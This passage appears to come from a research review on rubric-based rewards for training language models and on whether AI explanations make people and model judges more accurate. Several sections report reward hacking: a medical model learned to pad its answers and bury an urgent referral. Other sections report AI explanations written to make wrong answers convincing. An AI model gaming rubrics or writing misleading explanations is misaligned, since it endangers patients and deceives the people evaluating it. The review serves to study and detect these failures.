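*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal but attributes it to how the reward adds up criteria. In a weighted sum, a reminder to drink water can make up for failing to send someone to the emergency room. Training Qwen3-4B on such a reward raised its *coverage*, the paper's name for its score on HealthBench, from 26.6 to 32.1. HealthBench is a medical benchmark with criteria for each conversation. The model's *appropriateness*, based on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which required that the answer not bury its referral to a doctor in text.

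The researchers could see this incentive in the reward before training. They took the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in several ways and recorded how the reward changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point, so changes of that size mean little.

| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
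| Name a specific item without analyzing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key recommendation | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

If the two effects add, an answer that lost its key recommendation but named one more item would score about six points higher under the weighted sum.

In ProRubric, the paper's remedy, a model sorts each rubric's criteria before training into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets all the group's criteria. Each group also has a failure clause that cancels this credit if the answer makes a specified mistake, such as delaying urgent care. The middle column of the table shows the effect of grouping alone, with the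 original wording and no failure clauses.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

This is better evidence about causes than a correlation, because the grouped and overall-score versions used exactly the same criteria as the weighted sum. Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the damage. But even ProRubric recovered only 38% of the lost appropriateness. Missing criteria, the explanation that Mahmoud and colleagues favor, could account for much of the rest. ProRubric also still adds its groups' scores together, and in the table of edits, naming an item raises the score by exactly as much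 as deleting the key recommendation lowers it.

In medicine, asking the judge for one overall score worked as well as ProRubric and is much simpler. In science, a single score recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. Other proposed remedies keep the weighted sum. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step so that the rubric varies between steps, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training.

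Partial credit can cause trouble even when a program checks the criteria without error. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, trained a model to meet two constraints at once, such as starting its response with a verb. When one constraint was much easier and each earned half the reward, the model could end up learning only the easier one. It could learn both when only responses that met both were rewarded. On some pairs of constraints, however, the model learned nothing from the all-or-nothing reward, while partial credit worked.

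### Does a more accurate judge train a better model?

Shang and colleagues also tested how well a reward model's ranking accuracy predicts the results of training. They trained four language models with 13 reward models each and measured the improvement with a separate reward model. For each language model, the correlation between ranking accuracy and improvement was below 0.4, and in some settings negative.

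Their theory gives one reason. Ranking accuracy counts every mistake equally, but a mistake about an answer that the model almost never writes has little effect on training. In a simplified setting where training can adjust each answer separately, the score that determines an answer's probability grows at the rate

(probability of the answer) × (its reward − the average reward)

Suppose a model gives a mediocre answer 50% of the time (reward 0.8), an excellent one 1% of the time (reward 1) and a bad one the rest of the time (reward −1). The average reward is −0.08. During training, the mediocre answer's score grows about 40 times as fast as the excellent one's, and the model can keep giving the mediocre answer for a long time. A reward model that wrongly gave the mediocre answer −1 would avoid this, so it could train a better model.

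Verdicts can also be accurate but too coarse to learn from. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that mark each criterion true or false with judges that rate it from 0 to 10. Ratings led to better models in 10 of 16 comparisons. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, ratings did better in seven of eight, even though they agreed with three stronger models less often than its true-or-false verdicts did. With a smaller judge, ratings were usually more accurate but led to better models in only three of eight. Zhang and colleagues point to ties, which ratings produce less often. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a question when all its answers get the same score. Many of the differences between trained models were no larger than the variation between runs, so the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison.

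The order of the judge's verdict and critique also mattered. In 12 of 16 settings, models trained best when the judge gave its verdict first. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a weak judge that starts with the critique may write a poor one and then follow it, which would make the critique a kind of misleading help.

Rubrics can likewise improve a judge's verdicts without making the judge safe to train against. The rubrics in the experiments by Liu and colleagues failed to prevent hacking, even though they had raised the judge's agreement score with gpt-oss-120B from 88 to 90, and the score of an untuned version of the judge from 42 to 61.

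The choice of judge can change the result even when the rubrics stay the same. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base with five different judges. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, and the trained models scored from 0.296 to 0.339, so the worst judge produced about half the gain of the best. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers, the trained models scored from 34.5% to 40.6%.

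The judge that agrees best with experts or stronger models isn't always the safest choice for training. Mahmoud and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120B agreed with their frontier models on 92% of medical criteria, and GPT-4o-mini on 83%. But *Judging the Judges* reports that on a version of HealthBench that cut answers off at about 4,000 characters, the model trained with gpt-oss-120B scored 0.208, compared with 0.296 for the one trained with GPT-4o-mini and 0.266 for the untrained model. Training with gpt-oss-120B had made answers so long that 97% reached the cut-off. This test exaggerates the harm, since complete answers might have scored better, and GPT-4o-mini was also the grader. Each judge gave one overall score for the whole rubric, so padding occurred even without a weighted sum. A length penalty reduced it. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the penalty cut the average answer's length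 by more than half and raised the score to 0.314.

Averaging two judges didn't help either. The resulting model scored 0.307 on the full test, between the judges' separate scores of 0.296 and 0.338. When Liu, Harrington and colleagues also excluded the roughly 5% of answers on which the two disagreed most, the score rose to 0.347.

Ranking accuracy is a better guide when a judge only chooses among answers from a model that doesn't change. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models' accuracy scores strongly predicted their performance in best-of-N selection. For reinforcement learning, it also mattered whether the reward model and the trained model came from the same family. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the answer a judge picked beat a single ordinary answer in all 32 settings, and the average gain grew from 7.8 points with four candidates to 17.2 with 40. Those gains come from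 a grader that also used rubrics, but they fit the distinction between selection and training. Ranking tests measure something close to choosing among ordinary answers, and training can produce answers unlike any in the test.

A benchmark can also miss errors on other subjects. In *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) found that a rubric can pass its benchmark and still shift a judge's preferences in another domain, and that models trained on the judge's verdicts learn the shifted preferences.

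### Where training on rubrics did help

Some models trained on rubrics did improve on measures that were not part of the reward. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, training on science rubrics with an ordinary weighted sum raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond from 41.1% to 44.7% for the smaller model and from 42.9% to 49.8% for the larger one. On writing tasks, two judges from different model families that saw no rubric preferred the trained model in nearly every comparison.

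The same kind of edits to answers partly explains why results differ between subjects. In medicine, naming an item without analyzing it earned 32% as much reward as adding substance. In writing and science, it earned no detectable reward. Many science criteria require a particular derivation, so an answer can't meet them just by mentioning a term. Training seems more likely to help when the easiest way to meet the criteria is to do the task.

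That condition isn't enough, however. The science model's appropriateness still fell by 11.2 points, because the reward also favored correct material that nobody had asked for. Of the two outside judges, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 90%. A model can evidently get better at exam questions while its written answers get worse, at least according to some judges.

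HealthBench gains need similar care because 76% of the benchmark's weight is on presence-based criteria, so it rewards some of the same padding as the training rubrics. It can still detect damage from a bad judge. The medical model trained by Mahmoud and colleagues rose from 0.214 to 0.316 under the stronger judge, but under the weak judge it peaked at 0.293 and fell back to 0.277. Frontier models rating answers without rubrics also scored the trained model slightly lower overall than the original on HealthBench questions, at 4.41 against 4.64.

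The clearest success comes from a narrower task, rewriting questions as search queries. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to do this at the investment company Vanguard. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades, and the researchers turned the explanations into a rubric with four criteria. Before training, they checked that the rubric's scores agreed with expert judgments they had set aside. The reward combined the rubric score with a retrieval score, which a program calculated from whether the search found documents containing the answer.

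Without rewriting, the search put such a document in its top three results for 71.91% of questions. Training on the retrieval score alone left this at 71.94%, and adding the rubric raised it to 74.00%. The gain was about the same whether the rubric made up 15%, 30% or 45% of the reward. Another model then answered the questions from the retrieved documents. Two judges that had no part in training and never saw the rubric rated those answers slightly higher, averaging 0.755 against 0.743.

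Here the trained model sends queries to a search engine, which a query can't persuade, and padding a query with loosely related facts should retrieve worse documents. The rubric also came from experts' reasons, not from a search for whatever separated stored pairs. Bansal and colleagues did not train on the rubric alone, so their results don't show whether it would have held up without the retrieval score.

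Results are mixed for systems that select rubrics by their effect on a judge. Models trained on C2's preferences or EvoLM's rubrics did better on outside tests, but training with Rubric-ARM as the reward made a model worse at following instructions. Unlike Rubric-ARM, EvoLM kept revising its rubrics as the model's answers changed, so a criterion would stop earning reward once it no longer separated newer answers from older ones. That could explain EvoLM's better result, but the systems differ in too many other ways to be sure.

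## Do explanations that move people also make them more accurate?

Most of the judges so far have been models, but many explanations go to people, who read an AI's recommendation and the reasons for it and then decide for themselves. Researchers have studied such decisions for years, usually measuring how people respond to both right and wrong advice.

*Reliance* is how often a person follows the AI's recommendation. *Overreliance* is following it when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. A person and an AI achieve *complementary performance* if they are more accurate together than either is alone.

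### More agreement, same accuracy

Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 75 right. A person sees each answer and makes the final decision. In this invented example, the number before each arrow is for answers without explanations and the number after it is for answers with them.

| | Person follows the AI | Person overrules the AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right (75 questions) | 60 → 65, correct | 15 → 10, wrong |
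| AI is wrong (25 questions) | 10 → 15, wrong | 15 → 10, correct |

With the explanations, the person agrees with the AI on 80 questions instead of 70 but still gets 75 right, because they accept five more of its right answers and five more of its wrong ones.

Accuracy can also rise just because people agree with the AI more often. If explanations raised agreement by 10 points whether the AI was right or wrong, this person would gain 5 points of accuracy, because the AI is usually right. A slogan such as "Trust the AI" could have the same effect. Complementary performance is a stricter test, because someone who always follows the AI can only match its accuracy. To beat it, the person has to overrule the AI when it is wrong.

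### Book reviews, law exams and fact-checking

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that earlier studies claiming a benefit from explanations had not met this standard. In one, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with an AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87.0%.

They ran their own experiments with 1,626 people and chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as a person. Participants judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the LSAT.

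On all three tasks, people who saw the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than either people or the AI alone. On beer reviews they scored 89%, compared with 82% for people alone and 84% for the AI. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any task, and people who saw them scored 88% on beer reviews. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong.

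Book reviews were an exception. When the AI misjudged a review, explanations raised people's accuracy by about 5% compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less. Good explanations were harder to tell from bad ones on the LSAT questions, because one of the researchers had written a logical-sounding argument for every option, including the wrong ones.

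*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) had 80 people check claims that other people had written to be misleading. ChatGPT read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and explained whether the claim was true. The table shows how often people were right, split by whether ChatGPT's explanation reached the right answer.

| What people saw | ChatGPT right | ChatGPT wrong |
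|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Claim and Wikipedia passages | 79% | 54% |
| Claim and ChatGPT's explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Claim, passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Claim and ChatGPT's arguments for both answers | 73% | 56% |

Across all claims, explanations raised accuracy from 59% to 74%. The passages did about as well, at 73%, but took two and a half times as long to use. ChatGPT's own answers were right 78% of the time, so people would have done slightly better by always accepting them.

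The explanations did carry some information. People who saw only the claim reached the same verdict as ChatGPT 61% of the time when ChatGPT was right and 51% when it was wrong. With the explanation, these figures were 87% and 65%, so right explanations raised agreement by 26 points and wrong ones by 14. With 16 people in each group, that difference could be chance. If it is real, it may be partly because ChatGPT wrote clumsily, and a better writer would leave fewer clues that an explanation is wrong. Among people who resisted a wrong explanation, the most common reason was that it contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim false and then gave facts that supported it.

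Compared with a one-sided explanation, showing arguments for both answers reduced overreliance but lowered accuracy by 14 points on the claims ChatGPT had gotten right. Those claims were 78% of the total, so overall accuracy fell by about 6 points.

### Does more persuasive wording help?

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) varied how persuasively an AI's explanations were written. They asked 320 people to make 20 predictions each, either about whether a student would pass a class or about whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. One group saw only this information. The others also saw an explanation by GPT-4o in a neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive style.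 After each decision, participants learned whether they had been right.

Marusich and colleagues expected persuasive explanations to lower accuracy. They found no significant difference in accuracy among the four groups (p = 0.44), but reliance on the AI differed (p = 0.03). People followed the AI more often with neutral explanations than with none, and somewhat persuasive explanations had a similar but less certain effect. The extreme style worked less well, perhaps because its exaggerated language put people off.

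They then split the decisions by whether GPT-4o was right. Without explanations, people followed right predictions noticeably more often than wrong ones. Explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions by at least as much as on right ones, which narrowed that gap. This analysis was exploratory. Overall accuracy stayed flat, but an experiment of this size could easily have missed a small gain. If agreement had risen by 5 points for both right and wrong predictions, accuracy would have risen by only 2 points.

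Without explanations, 30% of people beat the AI, compared with 31% of those given neutral explanations and 23% and 24% of those given the two persuasive styles. These differences could also be due to chance. GPT-4o had seen the same table of facts as the participants, so its explanations could help only by interpreting those facts, which evidently helped people little.

Other recent findings are mostly similar. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, accept that language models' explanations score well for plausibility and coherence, but describe them as cues for trust rather than aids to decision-making. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports on a study of 228 experienced evaluators of innovation proposals, in which AI systems that explained their reasoning may have led to worse decisions than those that only gave a recommendation.

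*Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026) describes an experiment in which explanations did make participants' decisions more accurate. The explanations complemented what participants privately knew, but participants undervalued them. An explanation seems more likely to help when people know something the AI doesn't, since it can show them whether the AI's reasons already cover it.

### Explaining wrong answers on purpose

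In these studies the explanations supported whatever the AI had predicted. Ajwani, Javaji and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Generated Black-box Explanations Can Be Adversarially Helpful*, instead told models to argue for wrong answers. The researchers picked the most plausible wrong answer to each of 500 everyday multiple-choice questions. People rated how convincing that answer was, from 1 to 5, before and after reading an explanation.

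| Model that wrote the explanation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2.96 | 3.53 |
| Claude | 3.66 | 3.72 |
| ChatGPT | 3.74 | 3.84 |

All three increases were statistically significant, but only GPT-4's was large. The ratings before the explanations should have been about the same, since the questions and answers were the same. They differed by up to 0.78, more than any model's explanations raised them, so the three models' results are hard to compare. People rated GPT-4's explanations 4.68 out of 5 for factual correctness. Evidently, an argument made of carefully chosen facts can mislead without a single false statement. More than 60% of the explanations for these questions presented facts or evidence selectively. On a second task, judging whether one sentence implies another, over 90% of the explanations subtly changed the question.

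Ajwani and colleagues also used three language models as judges. Two of them, Vicuna and WizardLM, rated the wrong answers as more convincing after an explanation, and Mixtral did not. These results need caution because, for each judge, the paper reports exactly the same average ratings after explanations by all three writers, which is unlikely for three different sets of texts. The models' ratings of individual explanations did not correlate significantly with people's. If that is right, help chosen because it sways a model judge may not sway people, though the people also agreed poorly with one another.

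The experiment can't show whether explanations of right answers would have been more convincing, because every explanation argued for a wrong one. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of both right and wrong answers in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*. They asked 1,192 people to rate news headlines or trivia from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"). Participants then saw an AI's verdict, with or without an explanation by GPT-3, and could change their rating. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong.

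A wrong verdict alone raised people's belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation added another 0.32. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings of headlines more than honest ones did. Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations, like fake news, may benefit from novelty and emotion. Part of the difference could also come from their measure, which was how far a rating moved in either direction. Someone who already leans toward the truth has less room to move toward it than away from it.

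Deceptive explanations were less effective at increasing belief in false headlines when the stated reason would not have established the conclusion even if true. The published version, *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), also reports that people found logically invalid explanations less credible. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking did not clearly protect people, and those who said they knew a topic well were somewhat more likely to believe false headlines about it after a deceptive explanation.

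To isolate the effect of deception, the researchers balanced the explanations so that honest and deceptive ones were logically valid about equally often. This made the task unusually hard. In ordinary life, people defending a wrong answer may find it harder to produce a good argument, which would give listeners a clue.

### Speakers who wanted their listeners to be right

The best evidence that listeners benefit from this clue comes from *Explanations* (Graeber, Roth and Schesch, 2024). In the study, a group of speakers answered 15 questions about finance, such as whether actively managed investment funds earn more after fees than funds that track the market, and recorded 6,910 explanations of their answers. A second group of 1,103 people answered the same questions, then either saw one speaker's answer alone or also heard the explanation, and answered again.

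Seeing only a speaker's answer raised listeners' accuracy from 55.4% to 59.5%, while also hearing the explanation raised it from 55.2% to 62.7%. Nearly all of the difference came from listeners who started out wrong and heard a speaker who was right. Graeber and colleagues ran further versions in which people saw the speaker's stated confidence or read a transcript. The table shows how often people adopted an answer that conflicted with their own.

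| What people received | Switched from wrong to right | Switched from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 42.8% | 23.1% |
| Answer and speaker's confidence | 43.4% | 22.4% |
| Answer and transcript | 50.9% | 22.0% |
| Answer and recording | 55.8% | 22.9% |

A recording made right answers 13 points more persuasive and made no difference to wrong ones, a pattern that held for 14 of the 15 questions. These explanations were therefore informative, because their effect depended on whether the answer was right. Explanations by GPT-3 and ChatGPT, by contrast, made wrong answers more persuasive. The 2026 revision of *Explanations* describes the gain in average accuracy more modestly than before, but still finds that explanations spread truths without curbing falsehoods.

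The transcripts had about 60% of the recordings' effect on switches to the right answer, so most of the effect came from what speakers said rather than how they sounded. Research assistants then classified the arguments. The table covers the explanations that people heard from speakers who disagreed with them, sorted by the best argument in each.

| Best argument in the explanation | Speaker right | Speaker wrong |
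|---|---|---|
| Sound | 55.8% | 4.7% |
| Fallacious | 10.5% | 51.0% |
| Irrelevant | 17.7% | 22.6% |
| None | 16.0% | 21.8% |

A listener who could recognize a sound argument would have had an excellent guide to whether the speaker was right. Since the two kinds of speaker were about equally common, speakers who gave a sound argument were right about 92% of the time, compared with about 17% for those who gave a fallacious one. But argument quality accounted for at most a quarter of the extra benefit from right explanations.

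Some of the most persuasive arguments were fallacious. The claim that active managers can react quickly to the market appeared in 57.2% of explanations for the wrong answer, and it made listeners over 20 points more likely to adopt that answer. The claim that tracking funds aim for long-term growth had as large an effect in favor of the right answer. Graeber, Roth and Schesch (2025), in *Annotation Scheme and Survey Instructions for "Explanations"*, classify that claim as fallacious too, so many listeners evidently reached the right answer for a poor reason.

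A better predictor was *richness*, a score from 0 to 10 that GPT-4 gave each explanation for being detailed, well organized, nuanced and adapted to the question. Explanations of right answers were 0.76 standard deviations richer, and each additional standard deviation was associated with an 11.8-point rise in how often listeners adopted the answer. Differences in richness accounted for about 60% of the extra benefit from explanations of right answers. The researchers did not edit explanations to make them richer, so richness may partly reflect other signs that a speaker knew the subject.

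Speakers could win $10 if a listener gave the right answer after hearing them. This incentive is very close to the reward that the verdict-shift rule gives a helper, and under it, speakers gave informative help. But the speakers didn't know the right answers, recorded each explanation once and never found out which ones worked. A helper in training makes thousands of attempts and gets feedback on each one. Graeber and colleagues also warn that richness might stop indicating truth, or even indicate the opposite, when speakers gain from persuading people. Their example is political conspiracy theories, which are often very detailed.

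### Signs of expertise that a model can imitate

A rich explanation helps a listener only as long as ignorant speakers have trouble producing one. Tešić and Hahn (2023), in *The impact of explanations as communicative acts on belief in a claim*, found that people treat an explanation as a sign of expertise. Their participants read short dialogues. In one, Dave claims that quarantines ended the Black Death, and in some versions he adds that people stayed home and that wealthy people fled to the country. This describes how quarantine might work but offers no evidence that it ended the epidemic.

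In an experiment with 52 people, such explanations raised the speaker's average reliability rating from 45 to 58 out of 100. Statistically, these ratings accounted for about 90% of the explanations' effect on belief in the claims. This doesn't establish whether the higher ratings or the belief came first, because people may also consider a speaker reliable after being convinced by the claim.

A later experiment with 959 people therefore varied the speaker. Dave was either a high school student or a senior researcher, and the other dialogues had similar pairs. The table shows people's average confidence in the claims.

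| Speaker | Claim only | Claim and explanation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not an expert | 49.0% | 60.3% | 11.3 points |
| Expert | 64.8% | 70.0% | 5.2 points |

The explanation had twice the effect when it came from someone people had no special reason to believe. This is reasonable if explaining something well takes knowledge, because you then learn more from a student's good explanation than from a professor's, whose knowledge you already assumed. But a good explanation is poor evidence of a language model's knowledge, because models can write fluent explanations of their wrong answers. Tešić and Hahn measured trust but not accuracy, since they used only explanations that earlier participants had rated highly and didn't compare true claims with false ones.

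Other cues have similar problems. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon* (2025) reports nine experiments with 6,698 people, who found scientific explanations more satisfying when they contained jargon, even though it made the explanations harder to understand. Readers assumed that the technical terms filled gaps in the explanation. In *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information*, Graeber, Noy and Roth (2025) argue that when people pass on a claim they have heard, they tend to leave out information about how reliable it is.

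*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) tested political persuasion by chatbots, randomly assigning them different prompts and counting the factual claims in the resulting conversations. Prompts that produced more claims also tended to be more persuasive. Switching from one group of prompts to another increased persuasion and the number of claims more for GPT-4.5 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o than for an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, but it also reduced the accuracy of the claims more for the two newer models.

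In the finance experiment, more detail usually meant the speaker was right. In these conversations, the prompts that led the newer models to supply the most extra detail also made that detail less accurate. The two studies measured different things, since political opinions can't be scored as right or wrong and the researchers could only check the facts that chatbots cited. But the results fit the warning about speakers who want to persuade, and the chatbot result resembles what happened to models trained on medical rubrics, whose answers became more complete and less correct.

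### When is a change of mind good evidence?

A person who switches to the right answer after an explanation might have switched without it. In the finance experiment, about 66% of people who adopted a conflicting answer after seeing it alone ended up with the right one, compared with about 72% of those who also heard the explanation. A change of mind was fairly good evidence that the new answer was right, but most of that value as evidence came from the answer rather than the explanation.

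We can credit an explanation with making people more accurate only if it moves them more than the bare answer does, and if this extra effect is larger when the answer is right. The finance explanations passed this test. The explanations in the study by Marusich and colleagues appear to have failed it, as did the GPT-4o consultants who argued with people about COVID-19.

The differences between the two groups suggest when a change of mind deserves more weight. The finance speakers had no reason to win over a listener who was already right, and they had no practice at finding out what convinces people. A change of mind also deserves more weight when the reader can check the reasons, as most people could with the book reviews. Someone who knows nothing about a subject has to go by cues such as detail and confidence, which a model can add to any answer. People with only minutes to check an answer,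 like the evaluators in Wen and colleagues' experiments, are in a similar position.

Better decisions on new questions are stronger evidence that an explanation helped than a change of mind on the question explained. In *Peer Advice on Financial Decisions* (2018), Ambuehl, Bernheim and colleagues had people discuss financial choices in pairs and then decide privately. The participants learned something general, because their decisions improved even on kinds of problems they had not seen before, and copying their partners would have made those decisions worse. Like the tests Pruthi and colleagues ran on student models, this method does not count help that is useful on only one item.

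Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2026), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose valuing an explanation by how much it is expected to improve a particular decision. One of their measures is the best performance anyone could achieve with it. The finance experiment shows why that limit is useful to know. The quality of the arguments nearly gave away the right answers, but listeners made little use of it. An explanation can contain good information and still fail to change anyone's mind. The verdict-shift rule would give such an explanation no credit, and a helper trained on people's verdicts would learn to add whatever sways them, such as detail.

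## Which checks separate informative help from persuasive help?

The finance explanations counted as informative because they shifted listeners' views more when the speaker was right than when the speaker was wrong. A developer can test a model helper similarly by having it argue for both answers and checking whether its argument for the correct one shifts the evaluator's view more.

### Swapping sides

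In a *side-swap test*, the helper argues for the correct answer to a question and then, in a separate session, for the incorrect one. It gets matching instructions and the same number of attempts each time. The developer compares how far the judge moves toward the helper's answer in each session.

Suppose the judge starts undecided. Helper 1 moves the judge 2 units of log-odds toward either answer. Helper 2 moves it 2 units toward the correct answer but only 0.5 toward the incorrect one.

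| | Helper 1 | Helper 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the correct answer when the helper defends it | 88% | 88% |
| Probability of the correct answer when the helper defends the other | 12% | 38% |
| Average gain in log-probability of the correct answer | −0.43 | +0.14 |
| Probability of the correct answer after reading both arguments, if the shifts add | 50% | 82% |

Both helpers get the same label for defending the correct answer, but only Helper 2's arguments give the judge any clue about which answer is right. A judge that reads only Helper 2's argument for the wrong answer will still pick that answer, with 62% probability. A developer should therefore compare how far the arguments shift the judge, not just the verdicts.

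The test also catches bare labels, because "The answer is B" is as easy to write as "The answer is A". It can miss a worthless criterion on a single item. For example, counting digits favors Algeria, and there may be no equally strong trick that favors Greenland. Averaging over many items helps unless the trick tends to favor correct answers throughout the data. The test doesn't measure how well a helper chooses which side to defend. Helper 1 would make the judge very accurate if it always defended the correct answer, like the adviser in OpenTrust.

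Zaninello, Dessì and colleagues (2025) ran something close to a side-swap test in *Explanations explained*. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters were given the correct label and wrote explanations under two prompts, one requesting reasons the label was right and the other requesting conditions under which it might not hold. Software masked words that named the label. The same three models then acted as judges, and the table gives their average accuracy in percent.

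| Task and writer | No explanation | Explanation supports the correct label | Explanation contradicts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI, Llama | 50 | 64 | 42 |
| e-SNLI, DeepSeek | 50 | 95 | 60 |
| StrategyQA, DeepSeek | 57 | 85 | 49 |
| Italian sentence pairs, DeepSeek | 47 | 67 | 20 |

On the Italian pairs, DeepSeek's explanations lowered accuracy by 27 points when they contradicted the label and raised it by only 20 when they supported it. All three judges scored exactly 67% with supporting explanations and 20% with contradicting ones, so something in the text may have determined their answers despite the masking.

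A side-swap test is fair only if the helper argues for the wrong answer. On e-SNLI, even DeepSeek's contradicting explanations raised accuracy, but this may not be a sign of informative help. The researchers read some of the contradicting explanations that had led to right answers and found that DeepSeek had either refused to argue against the label or run out of space before doing so. The two prompts also weren't symmetric, since asking when a label might not hold doesn't give the writer a specific wrong answer to defend.

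A developer can also compare explanations of right and wrong answers across different items. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, did this with 14 models that judged answers to questions about images. Plain explanations cut the share of wrong answers the judges rejected from 42.4% to 29.7%, and the share of right answers they rejected from 23.3% to 12.6%. To interpret such changes, Cai and colleagues use two measures from signal detection theory:

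d′ = z(wrong answers rejected) − z(right answers rejected)

c = ½ [z(wrong answers rejected) + z(right answers rejected)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. Informative help raises d′, which means the judge gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Merely persuasive help lowers c, which means the judge accepts answers more readily. On average, c fell by 0.39 and d′ showed no clear change. Accuracy fell by less than 2 points, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the effect.

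Explanations did help one judge, GPT-5.6 Luna. With them, it rejected more wrong answers (38.5%, up from 28.1%) and fewer right ones (16.7%, down from 22.6%). On a separate set of images, though, explanations misled it too.

### Changing the judge

A *transfer test* gives the same help to a judge that took no part in the tagging and comes from another model family. It can expose help that exploits a quirk of one judge, such as a bias toward the word "concise".

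If the shift disappears, the help may still be good, because the second judge may be too weak to apply it or may interpret it differently. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026) describes an experiment in which five models wrote rubrics for two tasks. Agreement across model families was 0.7 to 0.8 for dialogue, on a scale where 1 is perfect, but below 0.2 for summaries of biomedical texts.

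If the shift persists, the two judges may share a weakness. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured how often judges make the same mistakes. If n judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the judges provide about as much information as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, the correlation was 0.56, so the three together were worth about 1.4 independent judges. They all erred together 7.7 times as often as chance would predict. Between frontier models and small open ones, the correlation was only 0.07. A second judge of a different capability may therefore be a better test than one from a different company, as long as it can follow the help.

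Checking with another model can't reveal a mistake that every model makes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports 38 items on one language test where all 32 judges disagreed with the human label. Either the judges share an error or the label is wrong, and asking another model wouldn't settle which. These studies also used ordinary responses. Help optimized against one judge may more often exploit weaknesses that other judges share. For example, the models trained by Liu, Yu and colleagues also fooled GPT-4.1.

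### Asking raters who don't know the label

Raters can judge whether the reasons in a piece of help are true and relevant without seeing the gold label, the tag or the judge's verdict. Hiding these keeps raters from approving a reason just because it leads to the recorded answer. This check can catch a criterion like the one about digits, even if that criterion changes several judges' verdicts. It is less likely to catch a well-written argument built from carefully selected facts, because the argument can persuade the raters too.

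The wording of the question makes a large difference. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) studied explanations of why a request had been denied. When a denial has several reasons, an explanation can name a real one and still give bad advice, because fixing that problem alone won't get the request approved. The researchers could check exactly which explanations would work, and they asked three language models to rate them.

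When the raters were asked whether the stated reasons were correct, they gave 84% to 89% of explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. On this question, a working explanation outscored one that wouldn't work only 56% to 62% of the time, counting ties as half, while guessing would give 50%. When the raters were asked whether acting on the explanation would succeed, GPT-6 Luna ranked such pairs correctly 97% of the time, Gemma-4-31B 92%, and Qwen3.8-27B only 67%. A developer should therefore test the raters on cases with known outcomes before relying on their ratings.

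A similar check for rubrics is to ask whether a wrong response could meet the criterion. If a question asks which of two countries is larger, for example, a response that invents an area for Greenland could meet a criterion that rewards precise figures, and a rater could mark it as met without knowing the right answer.

### Comparing with criteria that people wrote

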